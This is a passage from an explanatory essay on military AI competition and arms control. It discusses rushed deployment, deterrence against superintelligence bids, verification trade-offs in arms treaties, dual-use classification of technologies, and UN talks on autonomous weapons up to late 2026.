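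Scharre worries most that armed forces competing over AI will put it into use before they have tested it properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, and no rival was close to building the same aircraft, so armed forces cut corners even without an arms race. A belief that the enemy is about to get ahead would give them one more reason to do so. Scharre therefore wants officials to stop talking about an AI arms race, since the phrase itself could encourage shortcuts.

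Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), expect autonomous weapons to cause instability by making wars politically easier to start, largely regardless of the size of budgets. When machines replace soldiers, a government that starts a war loses fewer of its own people and faces less opposition at home. Strong countries could then attack weak ones with less political risk, and well-matched rivals could fight more small conflicts, any of which might grow. This could happen even if AI is no better than humans at any particular task, as long as the weapons can do soldiers' jobs.

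Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument is plausible but hard to test, because few armies have yet replaced many soldiers with machines. Public opinion might restrain governments less than they assume, in which case removing that restraint would change little. President Trump's decision in 2019 not to bomb Iran over a lost drone also shows that machines can make it easier to back down. Still, if Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right, an arms race between two countries could be stable by every measure, with flat budgets and steady numbers of weapons, while the countries fought more often than before.

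### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a very different kind of competition, in which one state tries to build a superintelligent system and use it to dominate everyone else. They compare this with nuclear deterrence. If a state made such a bid, its rivals could sabotage the project by hacking the computers that train the system or, in the extreme case, by bombing the data centre. Since every state knows this, none should dare to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already exists in outline. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build AI data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

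The main criticism is that nobody can say when an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. Satellites can detect a nuclear missile launch, but training a more capable model is gradual, and the same data centre may also serve banks and hospitals. A government could start a war over a commercial product if it guessed wrong, or might act too late if it waited for proof. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, considers this kind of uncertainty about rivals' progress the greatest danger in the years before such systems arrive.

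Fearon also questions whether the gain would justify the risk. A country that could still destroy several of its enemy's cities would remain very dangerous to invade, even for an opponent with far better AI. If governments believed that, they would have less reason to race or to bomb each other's data centres.

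## Whether agreements can separate military from civilian AI

A data centre that serves banks, hospitals and an army would alarm a rival country less if that country could check what was running in it. Arms control treaties often provide for this kind of check, but governments have rarely agreed to limit their weapons at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two rivals who expect to end up evenly matched could do so for less money. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

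### What inspectors need to see and what else they see

Coe and Vaynman consider fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, though the usual one, for why arms control agreements are rare, because a government that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, so an agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage.

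A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can conflict. A country that has promised not to arm considers a secret weapons programme. The programme lowers the country's payoff by 1 point a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding within the year. Success would leave the country 60 points better off than if the agreement simply collapsed, so the expected gain from a year of cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5 points.

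Keeping the agreement is worth 10 points more to the country than a collapse. If the country cheats, the agreement collapses if the weapons programme succeeds, because new weapons are obvious, or if it fails and the rival detects it. The programme has a 10% chance of success, so if p is the chance that the rival detects a failed programme, the expected loss from cheating is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9p). The country keeps its promise only if this loss is at least 5 points, the expected gain from cheating, so p must be at least about 44%.

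If satellites and spies would detect only 30% of secret programmes that violate an agreement, the agreement needs inspectors. Inspectors might raise the figure to 60%, but while looking for missiles they would also learn where the country's air defences are weak. If that knowledge made an attack worth more to the rival than the agreement, the inspected country would be better off refusing inspections. Sometimes no level of inspection can detect enough violations without revealing too much.

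Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and not because it was hiding weapons. Other governments could never be sure of that, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

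### Twenty-four weapons technologies

How badly these requirements conflict depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) rates technologies on distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use them). Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and their inspections reveal more about other military and economic activities when integration is high.

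Vaynman and Volpe rate distinguishability as high or low by asking whether a technology's military and civilian versions differ in appearance, manufacture and deployment, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. They rate integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy, based on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

They apply this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 cases:

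| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | 2 cases, both with agreements: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | 6 cases, 3 with agreements: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology |
| Wide use | 16 cases, all with agreements, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries: warships, aircraft, tanks and others | 5 cases, 1 with an agreement: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, modern biotechnology |

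Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone". The only agreement in that group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Rockets are a good example because the military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union launched its spacecraft with the same boosters and from the same sites as its missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stood on well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

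Military and civilian uses of space technology proved hard to separate. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

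American spy satellites also got better during those years, the Soviet Union caught up in numbers of missiles, and relations between the two countries improved and then worsened again. But the talks on anti-satellite weapons had already stalled by the summer of 1979, when the same two governments signed a second agreement on missiles, so bad relations alone can't explain why they failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons.

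### How firm the ratings are

Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This is a remarkable record, but some of the classifications depend on judgement.

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings in their table. Both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are used narrowly by militaries and widely by civilians. But they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology in the group where agreements are difficult but possible. If chemical technology were in the dead zone too, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has intrusive inspections, would be a clear counterexample. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory because no agreement exists, although the table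 records no attempt to reach one. They count hypersonic vehicles as neutral, even though there is no agreement on those either.

Aircraft raise a similar problem. Vaynman and Volpe rate them as easy to distinguish and widely used for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. That rating fits modern jet fighters, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe did limit combat aircraft, with restrictions on where and when inspectors could look. But in the early 1930s, aircraft were harder to distinguish, since a Junkers Ju 52 could be an airliner or a bomber. If Vaynman and Volpe had rated that period separately, as they did for rockets, aircraft would have been in the dead zone, and their theory would fit the failure of the Geneva plan, which proposed putting large aircraft under the League. The plan's failure also had strong political causes, so it would only weakly support the theory.

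The rating of nuclear technology is easier to accept. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but little else in a country resembles it, so inspectors who visit one learn little about tanks or air bases. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspections to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they didn't mention risks to their conventional forces. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

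Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". The differences between a military program and a civilian one are hidden in the code, and a government that showed its code might reveal the workings of many other systems.

But their study left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. They explain that including these would have made their results look stronger, because no agreements limit them, even though governments had little to gain from such limits anyway. They describe AI as an enabling technology, which makes it more like electricity than a tank, so their forecast applies the theory to a kind of technology they did not test. Agreements might instead limit the weapons that depend on AI. No treaty limited navies' use of electricity, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930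 limited the battleships that depended on it.

### Where military and civilian AI differ

Military AI may be easier to distinguish from civilian AI at some stages than at others. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea to foundation models, from the chips that train them to the way armies use them. Hickey works at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate models, but his ratings are mostly pessimistic.

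He rates military data and algorithms as hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and computing power as slightly easier. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has few customers, so outsiders can follow where the machines go. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. But none of this shows what the chips are used for, because a data centre that models the climate could also simulate a war.

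Military and civilian models become harder to tell apart as they improve. A program that only steers cars has few military uses, but a general model that can plan a company's deliveries can also plan an army's. Hickey suggests that governments test each other's models, which would show what a model can do without revealing how its makers built it. He compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. However, a test applies only to the version the testers receive, and the owner can cheaply train the model further the next day.

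Whether an agreement can limit military uses of AI depends largely on whether the software controls a physical weapon. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to rely on it in Europe, because it could stop missiles from Iran but not Russia's long-range ones. The hardware's limits made the American promise believable. Other countries can't get that reassurance when software only summarises reports or ranks targets. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff asked its model, so it could not have told foreign inspectors even if it had cooperated fully.

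Deployment determines how much a civilian advance helps an army. Hickey proposes measuring this as the ratio of military to civilian improvement. If a 10% improvement in civilian models raises military capability by 1%, the ratio is 0.1, and a rival has little reason to fear a new commercial product. In July 2024 he judged the ratio low because models were too unreliable for many military jobs. The Pentagon has since used a commercial model to rank targets in a war, so the ratio has probably risen, though nobody has measured it.

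### Limits that outsiders could check

Large training runs are the most visible target for an agreement. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 such chips about 87 days and draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. That is hard to hide from satellites. But adapting the finished model to military work might take a thousandth of the computing, or 100 chips for the same 87 days, which would draw 140 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary building.

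Inspectors could check a declared data centre without watching everything it did. The operator would save a sealed copy of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random and rerun the computation to confirm that the declared data and program turn one copy into the next. If 5% of the intervals concealed forbidden work, rerunning 60 of them would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of exposing at least one.

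The method runs into Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because rerunning the work requires the model and its data, which are what companies and armies most want to protect. A sealed machine that reported only whether the copies matched would reveal less, but both governments would have to trust whoever built it. It would also miss undeclared chips. Such a check would be one way to give rivals the view into each other's data centres that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend. It could help show that nobody was secretly training a far more powerful model, but it would not restrict the military use of existing models.

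Limits on specific weapons avoid some of these difficulties, and Hickey considers them more practical than limits on models. An agreement could cap the number of large uncrewed warships or bombers, which satellites can count regardless of the software on board. Small drones would be harder to limit. Vaynman and Volpe move drones into the dead zone starting in 2006, when cheap civilian ones began to resemble military ones. Checking a weapon's software would be harder still because, as Hickey points out, its owner can replace the software after the inspectors leave.

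In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover software that drafts a president's options. Outsiders cannot verify compliance without examining nuclear command systems, which are among the secrets governments guard most closely. A country may still comply if its missiles can survive a first strike, because it then loses little by waiting for a person to decide.

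Incident reporting requires the least disclosure. If one country's AI agents break into another's networks by mistake, a quick message might prevent retaliation. A government that had attacked deliberately would also call it a mistake, so the message would need evidence, such as records of the instructions the agents received. Those records would reveal information about only one event, and the government could choose what to include. Before the government can report anything, the company responsible must find out what happened, which took OpenAI nine days in the Hugging Face case.

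### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Most formal diplomacy on military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

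The UN conference on autonomous weapons gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the others accepted "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

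The new mandate still goes further than the old one. From 2024 to 2026 the experts could only formulate "elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations meeting report (2025). In a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, their chair said they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November decision a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

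The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* describes how a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start treaty negotiations failed because there was no consensus. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they are not binding. In October, 163 states backed a committee resolution there that called for negotiations. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, which mainly asked governments for their views.

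The countries that want a treaty could write one by themselves, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. The new treaty could still make a weapon disreputable, but it would not limit the armies that spend the most on military AI.

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Two drones can be identical except for a setting that makes one of them wait for an operator's approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves out systems like Maven, because officers approve the strikes. International humanitarian law, including its requirement to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, applies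 to both kinds of system.

Outside the UN, governments have tried voluntary principles. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a joint declaration, but the United States and China did not. In September, after President Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Both governments were willing to talk about accidents, probably because doing so does not require either of them to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

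### Informal restraint and verified limits

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where governments cannot verify limits on a technology, they should agree on how to behave. Governments might promise to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks, for example, and each could watch for intrusions without inspecting anyone's software. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly predicts that negotiators will combine limits on weapons they can monitor with rules against behaviour that might escalate a crisis. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under such rules a country discovers a violation only after the harm is done.

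Sceptics have a good argument in the record of unverified promises. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because officials want to protect the negotiating process. If so, inspections would not be enough, because someone must also act on what the inspectors find.

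Verified agreements don't always last either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Still, it lasted three decades, and neither government rebuilt the missiles it had destroyed.

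Politics can prevent an agreement before anyone discusses inspections. If a government seems eager to negotiate, its rival may demand concessions on other issues. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* gives the example of American officials who would not want to help Russia in Ukraine in exchange for arms control. But according to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that political uncertainty, after a change of leader or during social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible.

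Whether a promise needs verification depends largely on how much a country would gain by cheating successfully. In the earlier example, success was worth 60 points, and the agreement needed a 44% chance of detection. If success were worth only 15 points, the expected gain from a year of cheating would be 0.1 × 15 − 1, or half a point. The country would lose 1 point on average even if nobody detected the programme before it succeeded, so it would keep its promise without inspectors.

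A country would probably gain little by secretly breaking a promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch, at least if its nuclear forces are secure. The same is probably true of a promise to report accidents. But a government that secretly developed software to find a rival's missile submarines could gain an enormous advantage, and it could run the software in a data centre that looked like any other.
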